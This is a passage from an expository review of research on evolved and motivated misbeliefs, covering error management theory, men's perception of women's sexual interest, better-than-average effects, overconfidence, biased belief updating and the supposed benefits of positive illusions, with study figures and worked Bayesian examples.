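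McKay and Efferson pointed out that even here, a perfect Bayesian could follow streaks without losing anything, because every way of guessing earns the same on average when results are random. They proposed telling players in advance that there would be 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. After two hits, the chance of another would be 48 in 98, so guessing "hit" again would earn less on average than guessing "miss". Another option was to alternate tosses of two coins weighted in opposite directions, so that hits tended to follow misses. A player who expected streaks would then do worse than one who learned the pattern.

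Efferson and colleagues instead varied the costs and the supposed bias separately, first in a mathematical model and then in a laboratory experiment.

In the model, people learn from unclear signals about which of two states the world is in, say snakes or no snakes. Each person thinks that her signals are right with probability q. In fact, when there are no snakes, a bias makes her perceive "no snake" less often than she thinks, with probability q − α. She doesn't know about the bias, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. When there are no snakes, her belief in them will rise on average if

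p < α / (2q − 1),

where p is her current estimate of the chance that there are snakes.

A Bayesian's belief rises on average only when "snake" signals come more often than she expects. Suppose she thinks her signals are 90% reliable and α is 0.1. In a wood without snakes, she will get a "snake" signal 20% of the time. If she thinks there is a one in eight chance of snakes, she also expects a "snake" signal 20% of the time, so her belief has no tendency to move. A higher belief tends to fall and a lower one tends to rise, so she never learns the truth but stays fairly near it. Now suppose she thinks her signals are 60% reliable and α is 0.2. In the same wood, she gets "snake" signals 60% of the time, which is as often as she would expect if she were certain of snakes, so her belief keeps rising towards certainty.

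A moderate bias can thus drive people's beliefs to certainty when they regard the evidence as poor, but good evidence limits its effect. The paper overstates this protection because it treats 0.1 as the largest value α can take when signals are 90% reliable. By its own definition, α can be as high as 0.9, and any value above 0.8 would drive belief to certainty. A much stronger bias can therefore mislead even people who have good evidence.

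Efferson and colleagues recruited 670 people in Zurich for the experiment. In a typical session, one participant, the monitor, rolled a die to set a hidden state, and 34 others guessed whether it was red or blue. A one or two meant red and anything higher meant blue, so blue was twice as likely. Each guesser saw a private signal that was right 60% of the time, and then they guessed one after another. In some sessions they could see the earlier guesses.

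With equal costs, people won 3 Swiss francs for a right guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. With unequal costs, the stake rose to 6 francs when the state was red. A wrong guess then left a person 12 francs worse off than a right one if the state was red, compared with 6 francs if it was blue.

The prime for hyperactive agency detection, the supposed tendency to see hidden agents, was a change of wording. Some people read that their income would rise or fall. Others read, for the red state only, that "we" would reward or punish them. The wording did not affect what anyone earned, so if it had changed people's guesses, it could only have done so by changing how they thought about the task.

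Unequal costs raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. The wording had no detectable effect.

The jump was so large partly because of where the threshold fell. Someone trying to maximise her average winnings, with only her own signal to go on, would put the chance of red at 43% after a red signal and 25% after a blue one. With equal costs the threshold is 50%, so she should always guess blue. Doubling the cost of missing red lowers the threshold to 33%, so she should follow her signal and guess red a little under half the time. The participants guessed red more often than she would in both conditions. When the costs were equal, carelessness might explain the excess. When missing red cost more, copying others or liking the larger prize might explain it, but the choices alone can't rule out a distorted belief.

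Seeing other people's guesses hardly changed the average, but it mattered when the costs were unequal. The higher stake on red then offset the greater likelihood of blue, and groups who could see each other's guesses tended to settle on one colour, which might be the wrong one. A whole group can go wrong this way without anyone having a biased mind.

The wording's lack of effect is weaker evidence, because the prime may not have been strong enough. However, Efferson and colleagues cite another study that looked for this bias and did not find it. They propose replacing the hidden agents with real people in future studies. Their model also suggests looking for the bias where people's beliefs are already close to the truth, because a bias always stops beliefs from becoming fully accurate.

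### Do men overestimate women's interest?

Researchers have tested men's beliefs about women's sexual interest far more than the other beliefs that evolution is supposed to have biased. According to error management theory, men should overestimate that interest, because an ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman wanted him lost some time and effort, while one who failed to notice a woman's interest lost a chance to have a child.

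In 1982, before the theory was proposed, the psychologist Antonia Abbey had pairs of strangers, a man and a woman, talk briefly while a hidden man and a hidden woman watched. The men saw more sexual intent in the women than the women did. McKay and Efferson consider this kind of evidence better than behaviour in bars, because it seems that two observers who disagree about the same conversation can't both be unbiased. But they allow that both observers may have reasonable expectations based on different experience, since men and women grow up differently. If both kept watching for long enough, they might come to agree.

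Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, tried to show which sex was wrong about women's interest. They couldn't measure that interest directly, so they used women's reports of their own interest and of other women's. Women may understate their own interest to protect their reputations, and they may overstate that of other women, who are their rivals. The truth should therefore lie between the two reports, and if men's estimates are higher than both, men are probably overestimating.

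In the study that also found that women doubted men's commitment, 289 students considered situations such as a woman smiling repeatedly at a man at a party. They rated how likely it was that she wanted sex, from −3 (extremely unlikely) to +3 (extremely likely), and answered similar questions about men and about themselves.

| Average rating of | By the opposite sex | By others of the same sex | By themselves |
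|---|---|---|---|
| Women's interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |

As predicted, men rated women higher than women rated either themselves or other women. Women's rating of men fell between men's ratings of themselves and of other men. But the right-hand columns show that both sexes think other people of their own sex are keener than they are themselves. Women rated other women 1.35 points above themselves, three-quarters of the 1.81 points by which men's rating of women exceeded women's self-ratings. If self-ratings are accurate, women overestimate other women too. Men rated women less than half a point higher than women rated other women, and that difference is an error only if women are not underestimating each other.

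The theory also predicts that men will not overestimate their own sisters' interest, because they have no sexual opportunity to miss. Men rated their sisters much lower than other women, −1.03 against 0.02. But women, who should not have the bias under this theory, lowered their ratings even more for their brothers, from 1.37 to −0.50. This looks more like a general reluctance to think of a brother or sister as wanting sex than a male bias disappearing.

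Other studies ask people about real events. In *Evidence of systematic bias in sexual over- and underperception*, Bendixen (2014) repeated a survey that Haselton published in 2003, asking 308 students in Norway how often someone of the opposite sex had misjudged their interest. Women reported that men had overestimated their interest far more often than underestimated it, while men reported little difference between how often women had done each. The results were much like Haselton's, although Norway has greater equality between the sexes, and Bendixen takes this as evidence against the view that men learn the bias from their social roles.

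However, women notice more easily when a man wrongly thinks they are interested than when he wrongly thinks they are not. In the first case he will probably make a move, which the woman will remember. In the second he will do nothing, and she may never find out. McKay and Efferson's objection also applies, because if a man knows that his chance is 2% and tries anyway, she will remember him as someone who thought she fancied him.

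### What happens when researchers subtract

Laboratory studies often measure the bias directly by having a man and a woman meet, then subtracting the interest she reports from his estimate of it. Goetz, Lucas and Carré (2024), in *Under the influence*, did this with men who met a woman working for the experimenters. On average, the men rated her interest in a short-term affair at 3.20 and she rated it at 2.51, so by this measure they overestimated it by about 0.7 points.

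Subtracting her rating from the men's assumes that her answer is accurate. If her real interest was 3.2 and modesty made her report 2.5, the men judged her correctly and the whole 0.7 difference is her understatement. We can't tell from the scores which happened. *Research suggests that men have accurate perception of women's sexual interest* (Lerner, 2014) describes research by the psychologists Perilloux and Kurzban, who used the possibility of understatement to question the evolutionary account. They found the usual difference between men's and women's ratings, but suggested that part of it came from women reporting less interest than they felt. Murray and colleagues replied in 2017 with a preregistered study, meaning they had fixed their predictions in advance, and concluded that men do overestimate.

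Subtracting a woman's reported interest from a man's estimate can also create a misleading link between the bias and other traits. Suppose a man can't read women and guesses 4 out of 7 for everyone. An attractive woman with plenty of admirers gives him a 2, and a less attractive one gives him a 4. He scores as overestimating the first by two points and judging the second perfectly, although he thought the same of both. A researcher could report that beauty makes men overestimate when it had only made women choosier. The thesis *Sexual misperception* used this kind of score to study brief meetings and found that a woman's physical attractiveness was a key predictor of how likely men were to overestimate her interest. *The Misperception of Sexual Interest* (Perilloux, Easton and Buss, 2012), a study of 199 people, found that men who rated themselves as more attractive overestimated more. Some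 of this may be real, but it is hard to know how much without looking at men's estimates and women's reports separately.

Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019) separated belief from action in *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*. They arranged 3,850 three-minute speed dates among 1,226 heterosexual students. After each date, both people rated their own interest and the interest they thought the other had, from 1 to 7. The researchers then estimated how perceived interest depended on the partner's reported interest, the rater's sex and other factors.

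Men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did, after adjustment for age and for what partners reported. Both sexes were poor judges. When a partner's reported interest was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher, raters perceived only about 0.1 points more interest. When a rater's own interest was one standard deviation higher, he or she perceived 0.54 points more. Once the researchers also adjusted for raters' own interest, their openness to casual sex and how attractive they thought themselves, the difference between the sexes fell from 0.44 to 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero.

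Lee and colleagues conclude that people project their own interest onto others, and that men do it more only because they are more often interested. They admit that people might instead become interested in those who seem to like them, but in their data this explained only about a quarter of the difference between men's and women's interest. A defender of the theory could reply that projection is how the evolved bias works, but Lee and colleagues think this unlikely, because selection could have raised men's estimates directly without creating a link between desire and perception. A general habit of assuming that other people feel as we do would explain the results more simply. This habit could still have helped people find mates, but it would have helped both sexes.

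They also argue that women's understatement can't explain the result, since men's projection would not make women report more honestly. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because the analysis uses a woman's rating of her own interest twice, as what her partner should have perceived and as the feeling she might project onto him. If women understate their interest, the gap between men's and women's interest will look larger than it is, and adjusting for projection will remove too much of the difference between the sexes. The study does show that people's own desire is associated with the interest they perceive in others, but it is less certain that men have no remaining bias after adjusting for projection.

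Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, disagree with Lee and colleagues on that point. In their own speed-dating study, the effect of projection depended on the person's sex, so they see the two explanations as complementary. But they had 67 participants, so their estimate is much less precise.

### Separating skill from leaning

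Signal detection theory avoids the subtraction by measuring people's sensitivity to interest separately from their criterion for seeing it. Brandner, Pohlman and Brase applied it to men's supposed overestimation of interest in two studies, which PsyPost covered in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*. Using the method still requires knowing whether the interest was real. The researchers told PsyPost that they hoped to use videos of people who really were or were not interested in each other, which would also provide many more cues.

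Obrecht and Agrillo (2026) note in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* that participants in the second study were 44 on average, against 19 in the first, and misjudged more. The second study also used more ambiguous material, so age may have had nothing to do with the increase. Ambiguity should produce errors in both directions, so more misjudgment does not necessarily mean more overestimating.

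Most studies in the field have used young participants. Obrecht and Agrillo reviewed 63 publications and found an average age of 22.9. They also collected results that count against a universal bias. For example, men in long-term relationships tend to underestimate their partners' desire. One could explain this by saying that a settled man loses more by taking his partner's desire for granted, but after-the-fact explanations like this make the theory hard to test.

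Older men could provide a better test, but only if researchers commit to a prediction beforehand, because the theory could fit either result. A bias that serves reproduction might fade as fertility declines. Obrecht and Agrillo note that the theory could equally predict that the bias will persist or grow, because an old man has few chances left to reproduce and each is worth more to him.

A man's current arousal may matter as well as his age. Hedrih (2026), in *Men who think they are attractive*, reports a study in which heterosexual men saw pictures of women and judged the intent behind their behaviour. The more aroused a man was, the more sexual intent he saw. This is consistent with projection, but error management theory doesn't predict it without an extra assumption, because a man loses as much by missing an opportunity whether or not he is aroused.

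## What people do to protect their self-image

It is easier to tell whether a man has misjudged himself than whether he has misjudged a woman's interest, because nobody else can check what she felt. Researchers can test his view of himself by giving him a quiz, asking how well he thinks he did and marking his answers. With such quizzes and simple questionnaires, they have found several habits that are easy to confuse.

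### Causes, comparisons and certainty

Self-serving attribution affects how people explain what happens to them, such as a student's good and bad marks. The better-than-average effect is a bias in comparison, in which most people in a group rate themselves above its average member. Someone can have one habit without the other. For example, a student might blame the examiner for a bad mark while admitting that most of his classmates are cleverer.

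Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three meanings of overconfidence. A student who thinks he got five of ten questions right, but got three, overestimates himself. If he thinks he came top when half the class beat him, he overplaces himself. Overprecision is being too sure of an answer. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a number, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Overprecision need not be flattering, since a student can also be too sure that he failed.

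About three-quarters of the studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of each answer. This mixes up two of these meanings, because someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur rather than a precious stone is also too sure that she got the question right.

Motivated reasoning is a way of reaching a belief. It can lead to any of these habits, but none of them is proof of it. For example, a man whose friends only praise him may overrate himself without any bias in his reasoning.

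### How people reach the conclusion they want

The student can't believe he is clever just because he wants to be. According to Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), he tries to build a case that would persuade an impartial person, but his wish biases how he does so. He searches his memory for evidence that he is clever, so he recalls more successes than failures. He may also use what he knows to form a new theory, such as that people with his sort of personality do well at university.

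People are also likely to demand more proof before accepting evidence they dislike. In an experiment published in 1987, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but among men, consumption made no difference.

Each of these steps resembles honest thinking, so he does not notice the bias. He doesn't realise that he has consulted only part of what he knows, or that with a different wish he might have argued himself into the opposite view. But having to justify the belief also limits him. In Kunda's words, people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits". A student who has failed every exam will find it hard to argue that he is good at them, and will probably have to accept that he is not.

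A wish to be accurate, by contrast, can reduce bias. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this worked only if people knew they would have to justify their judgments before they saw the evidence, which suggests that knowing this changed how they took the evidence in. Wanting to be accurate doesn't help people who know no better method. Hindsight bias, for instance, persists even when people are trying to be accurate.

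Kunda was answering critics who had argued in the 1970s that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. For example, a student who has usually done well has good reason to think that one bad mark was a fluke, even if she has no wish to protect her self-image. Kunda's account of the mechanism shows how motives could affect reasoning, but the critics' objection still applies to much of the evidence that follows.

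### How large the effects are

*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies and found that people were more likely to attribute good events than bad ones to causes that lay in themselves, would last and would affect the rest of their lives. The average size of this self-serving bias was d = 0.96, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The effect was 1.05 in American samples, 0.70 in other Western ones and 0.30 in Asian ones. Among people with depression it was only 0.21.

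These figures measure how differently people explain good and bad events, not how often their explanations are wrong. Blaming circumstances is sometimes correct, as with the able student who suspected an unfair paper.

The result for depression might suggest that depressed people see themselves accurately, an idea called depressive realism. The meta-analysis *Depressive realism* found that both groups leaned towards a positive view, by 0.14 among depressed people and 0.29 among others. Studies that judged people against an objective standard were less likely to find that depressed people were more realistic. So depressed people seem somewhat less biased than others, but not free of bias.

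*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with 965,307 participants to measure how strongly people rate themselves as better than average. The average effect size was 0.78, which means that about 78% of people put themselves above the middle of the scale if ratings follow a bell curve. In a survey of a million American school pupils, 60% thought they were above average in athletic ability and 85% in getting along with others.

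The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51). It is also larger for vague qualities than for precise ones, as Kunda's account predicts, because it is easier to argue that you are kind than that you are fast. Zell and colleagues estimated what would remain if journals had strongly favoured studies that found the effect. On the harshest assumption, the overall figure fell to 0.50, but the figure for abilities fell to 0.09. The evidence that people overrate themselves is therefore strongest for qualities that cannot be scored objectively.

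Culture affects which qualities people inflate. In 11 samples that used the same methods for both groups, the effect was 0.98 for people in Western countries such as the United States and 0.40 for East Asians. In the three samples that separated types of trait, the effect for traits such as independence was much larger among Western participants (1.20 against 0.41), but the groups were about equal on traits such as loyalty and cooperation (0.96 and 1.03). Three samples are few, but they suggest that people everywhere may inflate the qualities their society admires. If so, any inherited tendency would be a general one, and culture would determine which qualities it applied to.

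Some of the better-than-average effect has nothing to do with vanity. People also rate randomly chosen strangers as better than average, apparently because any individual seems more appealing than a faceless group. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also rate themselves above particular individuals. In another experiment, researchers assigned the average person the same rating each participant had earlier given himself, and the participants still rated themselves higher. A further study found a larger effect among people who had just received bad news about their intelligence than among people who hadn't. Wounded pride would explain that result. Zell and colleagues also allow another explanation, that people look for evidence to confirm whatever they already believe about themselves, flattering or not.

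### Why an easy quiz makes people feel superior

The better-than-average effect reverses when the task is hard. In seven samples that measured both easy and hard abilities, the effect was 1.10 for easy ones and −0.52 for hard ones. People typically rank themselves below average at things like juggling, which a simple wish to feel superior wouldn't explain.

Moore and Healy explain it by how little people know. After a quiz, a person has an imperfect idea of her own score and an even vaguer idea of everyone else's. Suppose she expected an average of 5 out of 10, but the quiz turns out to be easy and her impression is that she got 9. That impression may be partly wrong, so her estimate of her own score should fall between 5 and 9. It is weaker evidence about other people, because she may have been good at the quiz, so her estimate of their scores should stay closer to 5.

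The weights come from Bayes' rule. Suppose the variance, a measure of spread, is 4 for quiz difficulty, 2 for differences between people and 2 for errors in her impression. She should then move (4 + 2)/8, or three-quarters, of the way from 5 to her impression when estimating her own score, but only 4/8, or half, of the way when estimating other people's scores.

| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
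| What she and others actually scored | 9 | 1 |
| Her estimate of her own score | 8 | 2 |
| Her estimate of other people's scores | 7 | 3 |

Moore and Healy report that quiz-takers underestimate their scores on an easy quiz but still think they beat the others, while on a hard quiz they overestimate their scores but think they lost to the others. This pattern also explains why researchers who set hard trivia questions tend to find overestimation, while those who ask about driving find overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than others.

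### Why most drivers can think they are better than average

*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) showed that most drivers can place themselves in the better half without any of them being deluded. Researchers had long assumed otherwise, because only half of all drivers can be there.

In one of their examples, a third of drivers are skilled and never cause an accident, a third are middling and have a 40% chance of causing one in a given period, and a third are poor and have an 80% chance. At first, nobody knows which kind of driver they are. Out of 150 drivers, 50 skilled, 30 middling and 10 poor ones cause no accident in the first period. Each of these 90 should think they have a 56% chance of being in the top third. Their average chance of causing an accident in the next period is 22%, against 40% for all drivers. So 60% of drivers can reasonably call themselves better than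 average, though some of them will be wrong.

Benoît and Dubra's theory limits how many reasonable people can be optimistic, though. If a fraction x of a group each think they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, their beliefs can all be reasonable only if x × q is no more than y. Suppose seven people in a group of ten each think they have at least an even chance of coming in the top three. If they were right, an average of at least 3.5 of them would come in the top three, which is impossible. Six people could all reasonably believe it, for example if they had learned that they have mathematics degrees and the other four do not.

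In the most cited survey, 82.5% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30% of their group. If each meant that she was at least 50% likely to be there, and those probabilities were accurate, at least 41% of drivers would be expected to be in the top 30%, which is impossible. But the drivers weren't asked what they meant. Someone might think there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. His IQ is then probably above the average of 100, but the mean of his estimates is 97, so he could honestly say that he is above or below average.

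### Betting on oneself

To get round this ambiguity, researchers can ask people to bet. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, let participants try to win $10 either by scoring well enough on a quiz of logic and maths puzzles or by drawing from a bag of poker chips with known odds. When they had to score in the top half to win, 74% bet on themselves over an even chance in the draw. That is within the limit for rational people, though it looks vain. When they had to score in the top 30%, 52% still bet on themselves over an even chance, and up to 60% of rational people could have done so. The paper concluded that the participants might be perfectly rational.

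In a later version of the paper, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) compared the same bets with people's scores. If everyone who bet on reaching the top 30% had at least an even chance of getting there, about half or more should have done so. Only 33% did, and a rational group would do that badly less than 1% of the time. In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of scoring in the top half, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Their average was 67%, whereas a rational group would average 50%, or at most about 52% because of rounding.

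The excess came from students with middling results on a five-question practice quiz. Those who got all five right gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% of them succeeded. Those who got three or four right were almost as hopeful, but only about 40% of them succeeded. They may have flattered themselves, or they may not have realised how easy the practice quiz was, since they could not see that 31 of the 74 students had got full marks. That would be a misjudgment of other people, like the one on Moore and Healy's easy quiz. Benoît and colleagues' test relies on people understanding what sort of quiz they are taking.

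The first experiment also tested whether people overplace themselves because they want to be clever. Before they bet, some participants read that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligent people earn more, have better health and live longer. If the motive mattered, these participants should have bet on themselves more often. They bet no differently, and they scored worse, with 16.6 correct answers out of 20 against 18 for the others. The result doesn't support a motive for overplacement, though perhaps everybody already wanted to be clever.

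People may also bet on themselves because they enjoy it. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* points out that people like control over what happens to them, so they may prefer a bet on their own skill to an equally good bet on a poker chip. If so, their bets make them look more confident than they are. The incentives in the second experiment were too weak to rule this out, because a student who overstated her chances by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average. The published version of the study, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), therefore says only that the results can't come from rational people "who care only about money".

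Even with these doubts, a gap of 15 points or more on an easy quiz is hard to dismiss, though it isn't universal. Benoît and colleagues count two other teams whose sound tests found overplacement and two whose sound tests did not.

### Good news and bad news

Researchers can learn more by giving people evidence about themselves and measuring how their beliefs change. Here too, correct reasoning can look like vanity. Suppose a message tells a person whether she is in the top half of a group, and such messages are right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, good news multiplies her odds of being in the top half by 3, and bad news divides them by 3.

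| Her belief beforehand | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 92% | 57% |

Someone who starts at 20% and follows Bayes' rule exactly rises by 23 points on good news and falls by only 12 on bad news, so she seems to give more weight to the good news. A researcher who compares the raw changes will therefore find apparent optimism in people with low expectations and apparent pessimism in people with high ones.

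Many studies of optimism ask people how likely some event is to happen to them, tell them how common it is and then ask again. *Optimism where there is none* ran three versions of this experiment, with a total of 300 participants, using events that were neither good nor bad. The usual analyses still produced what looked like optimistic updating. This bias came from the method, which casts doubt on earlier findings that relied on it.

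In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) gave 656 students an IQ test and asked how likely they were to be in the top half. Each student then received four messages about whether they were, each right 75% of the time, and gave a new estimate after each one. The researchers compared each change in estimate with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. To encourage honesty, they asked students what chance of winning a prize in a lottery would be as attractive as winning it for a score in the top half.

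On average, students changed their beliefs by only 35% as much as they should have. Someone who was 50% confident and got good news would move to about 59% instead of 75%. Students who got good news also changed their beliefs 15% more than those who got bad news. The clearest evidence of bias came from students who got two good messages and two bad ones, which should have cancelled out but left them more confident.

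Mobius and colleagues then repeated the experiment with students judging how well a robot had done. The students' updating was much closer to Bayes' rule, so bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain the bias in the main experiment. Students with high IQ scores were as biased as those with low ones. About 10% of students were willing to pay to avoid learning whether they were in the top half, and less confident students were more likely to do so. Someone who wanted information only to make better decisions would never pay to avoid it.

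Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, reported that people who received good news about their own intelligence or looks updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. After bad news, their updates were erratic and took too little account of how strong the evidence was, and they became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral version of the task, the direction of the news made no difference.

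Other researchers have not found this asymmetry. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2019) compared news about the self, news about money and neutral news, and found no difference in how people treated them. *Belief updating* found no asymmetry when only money was at stake. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) tested more than 1,500 people on subjects that matter to people but don't reflect on them, such as cancer survival and infant mortality. Participants were no readier to trust good news than bad. This last result is precise enough to be strong evidence against a general bias towards believing good news.

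Any bias seems to depend on the news being about oneself. Even then it is modest, and it did not appear in Coutts's study or in an earlier experiment with 78 people that Mobius and colleagues cite.

### Room for excuses

On Kunda's account, bias should depend on how easily a person can find an excuse. Feedback about only one's own score leaves little room for excuses. In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave people feedback that depended on both their own ability and a teammate's, and people updated their beliefs in a biased way. When a random factor replaced the teammate, the bias disappeared. This might be why simpler experiments often find no bias, since they leave out other people, who are involved in most successes and failures outside the laboratory.

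In a computer task in *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill* (2025), players made movements and received feedback that sometimes reflected how well they had done and was sometimes random. When they had to judge which it was each time, they credited their successes to skill and blamed their failures on chance.

Blaming luck for failure and taking credit for success could be reasonable. Suppose half the rounds are random, with a 50% success rate, and the player succeeds in 80% of the others. The chance that a round was random is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, after a failure, but only 38% after a success, so an accurate player would usually show the same pattern. The study therefore used mathematical models of the players' choices to look for bias beyond this. It found that players had a distorted view of their own ability, leaned towards the positive when feedback reflected skill, and were too confident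 when they blamed something outside themselves.

The distorted view of ability may help to reconcile these two findings. A player who overestimates her ability will find luck a plausible explanation for her failures, even if she reasons correctly from that belief. Coutts and colleagues measured how people's beliefs about themselves changed, not how they explained each failure.

Excuses may also matter when money is at stake. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants had to judge which of two urns a signal came from, with two competing models of how the signals arose. When one urn paid more, they rated it 1.7 percentage points more likely on average. The effect was larger among the roughly one-third of participants who relied on whichever model fitted the signal best than among those who followed Bayes' rule. Having a choice of explanations seems to make wishful thinking easier.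 But the effect was small, and the participants stood to gain money rather than a better opinion of themselves.

### Forgetting the bad news

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on an IQ test and measured their beliefs either straight away or a month later. Good feedback had a lasting effect, while bad feedback lowered people's opinion of themselves at first but then faded in its effect. People also recalled bad feedback less well than good.

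This selective forgetting is Kunda's biased memory search, observed over time. It differs from ordinary forgetting, which would weaken good and bad news alike, and it means people can respond properly to bad news when they receive it and still overrate themselves later. It may also explain how people can stay overconfident through years of exams, rejections and defeats, even though experiments on updating find little bias.

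People who had an incentive to be accurate showed less of this bias. This suggests that they still had at least some of the bad news in memory and could recall it when they had a reason to try. The incentive might instead have made them admit what they had remembered all along. In that case, the bias would be partly in what people say about themselves and less in what they believe.

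## What an inflated self-view could do for the person who holds it

People who forget their failures go on overrating themselves, and sooner or later they act on that opinion. Some researchers think people can gain from overrating themselves even if nobody else knows they do it. Confidence might make them healthier and more persistent, or lead them to compete for things that someone with a more accurate self-view would leave to a rival.

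### Why feeling good is not enough

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people have positive illusions about their qualities, their control over events and their future. They thought that these illusions made people happier, kinder and better at their work, although many psychologists regarded an accurate view of oneself as a mark of mental health.

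Happiness is not itself an evolutionary benefit. If contented people raise two children on average, while people who worry about everything keep a closer watch and raise three, natural selection will favour worrying, however unpleasant it is. Pain is unpleasant but useful for a similar reason, since a man who felt nothing when he broke his leg would probably walk on it. McKay and Dennett warn against confusing human happiness with genetic fitness, and mention insects whose males are decapitated while mating.

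Natural selection does not favour a flattering belief that only cheers people up. The good mood has to lead to something else, such as harder work or better health, that leaves people with more descendants.

### Confidence as a spur to effort

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2002 that confidence helps people who put things off. Suppose revising for an exam causes a student 4 units of discomfort tonight, passing is worth 10 units to her next month, and she will certainly fail if she doesn't revise. A week ago, she would have said revising was worthwhile if it gave her more than a 40% chance of passing. Tonight she gives future benefits half their proper weight, so passing seems worth only 5 units and she revises only if she thinks her chance is above 80%. If her real chance is 60% and she knows it, she doesn't revise. If she wrongly thinks it is 85%, she revises and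 gains 2 units on average.

The same belief would harm a student whose real chance was 30%, because she would spend 4 units for an average return of 3. The people in Bénabou and Tirole's model also know that they tend to forget their failures, so they partly discount their good opinion of themselves. Where confidence does help, it helps only because the student undervalues the future. Selection could have corrected that directly, unless undervaluing the future was useful in other ways, for instance because many of our ancestors died before they could collect later rewards.

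In 2004 Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite, also economists, modelled people who perform better when they are confident, like the student in the first section whose belief in a 70% chance raised his real chance from 40% to 55%. These people learn their chances from experience but remember successes better than failures, so they overestimate themselves. Some exaggeration leaves them better off than accuracy would, but too much leads them into ventures they should avoid. The objection that a sensible policy could replace the false belief doesn't apply here, because the improvement comes from being confident, and a student who knows that his chance is 40% and tries anyway doesn't get it.

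### The candidate that McKay and Dennett accepted

McKay and Dennett looked for cases in which the false belief itself does some good, like the wrong time on their imaginary alarm clock. A tendency to expect success does not qualify merely because it helps on average, since each failed attempt is still a loss. An athlete who must believe that she will win gold to have any chance of silver does qualify, because her false belief helps her win silver.

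In their view, the strongest evidence that flattering beliefs lead people to do useful things comes from how people see their loved ones. In one line of research, 95% of people rated their partners above average for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. In another study, 86% of parents credited their children with more good qualities than the average child, and parents who did this more were more satisfied with parenthood. Looking after a family affects how many descendants a person has more directly than good spirits do. But satisfied parents do not necessarily take better care of their children, and their satisfaction may be what leads them to see their children more favourably.

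McKay and Dennett's case for the benefits of self-flattering beliefs relies mainly on evidence about health. In the late 1980s, researchers followed gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than men who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. The men who accepted death may still have noticed something about their bodies that these measures missed. Researchers have also found that adults who flatter themselves have a smaller cardiovascular response to stress, which suggests how denial could protect health.

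McKay and Dennett think the benefits of self-flattering beliefs do not depend on the beliefs being false. If expecting to recover helps a patient recover, it does so whether or not the expectation is justified. They therefore expect selection to favour certain ungrounded beliefs, which will be false in some people and true in others. They also think there is a limit, because people who greatly overrate themselves will come to harm.

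In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett replied to commentators who had disagreed with them from both sides. Some saw no convincing evidence for any useful false belief, while others thought there was so much evidence that nobody should presume false beliefs are harmful.

### Are people who flatter themselves better off?

Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, combined 299 samples totalling 126,916 participants. They define self-enhancement as a tendency to keep an unrealistically positive view of oneself. Personal adjustment covers satisfaction with life, good and bad moods, and depression.

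People who flattered themselves more reported being better adjusted, with a correlation of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone in the more self-flattering half of the population has about a 56% chance of being in the better-adjusted half. The correlation was similar in American samples (0.18) and East Asian ones (0.23). It was no larger among people living through illness or other hardship (0.16), although several psychologists have suggested that positive illusions help most in bad times.

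A person who exaggerates his intelligence on one questionnaire may exaggerate his happiness on the next. Replication Index, a blog that criticises weak psychological research, raises this objection to much of the evidence for positive illusions. It cites a study that claimed to have avoided the problem but found no significant link between self-enhancement and mental health as rated by participants' peers. When Dufner and colleagues looked at studies in which other people judged how well adjusted someone was, the correlation with self-enhancement fell to 0.12, so exaggerated happiness may explain some of the original correlation but probably not all of it.

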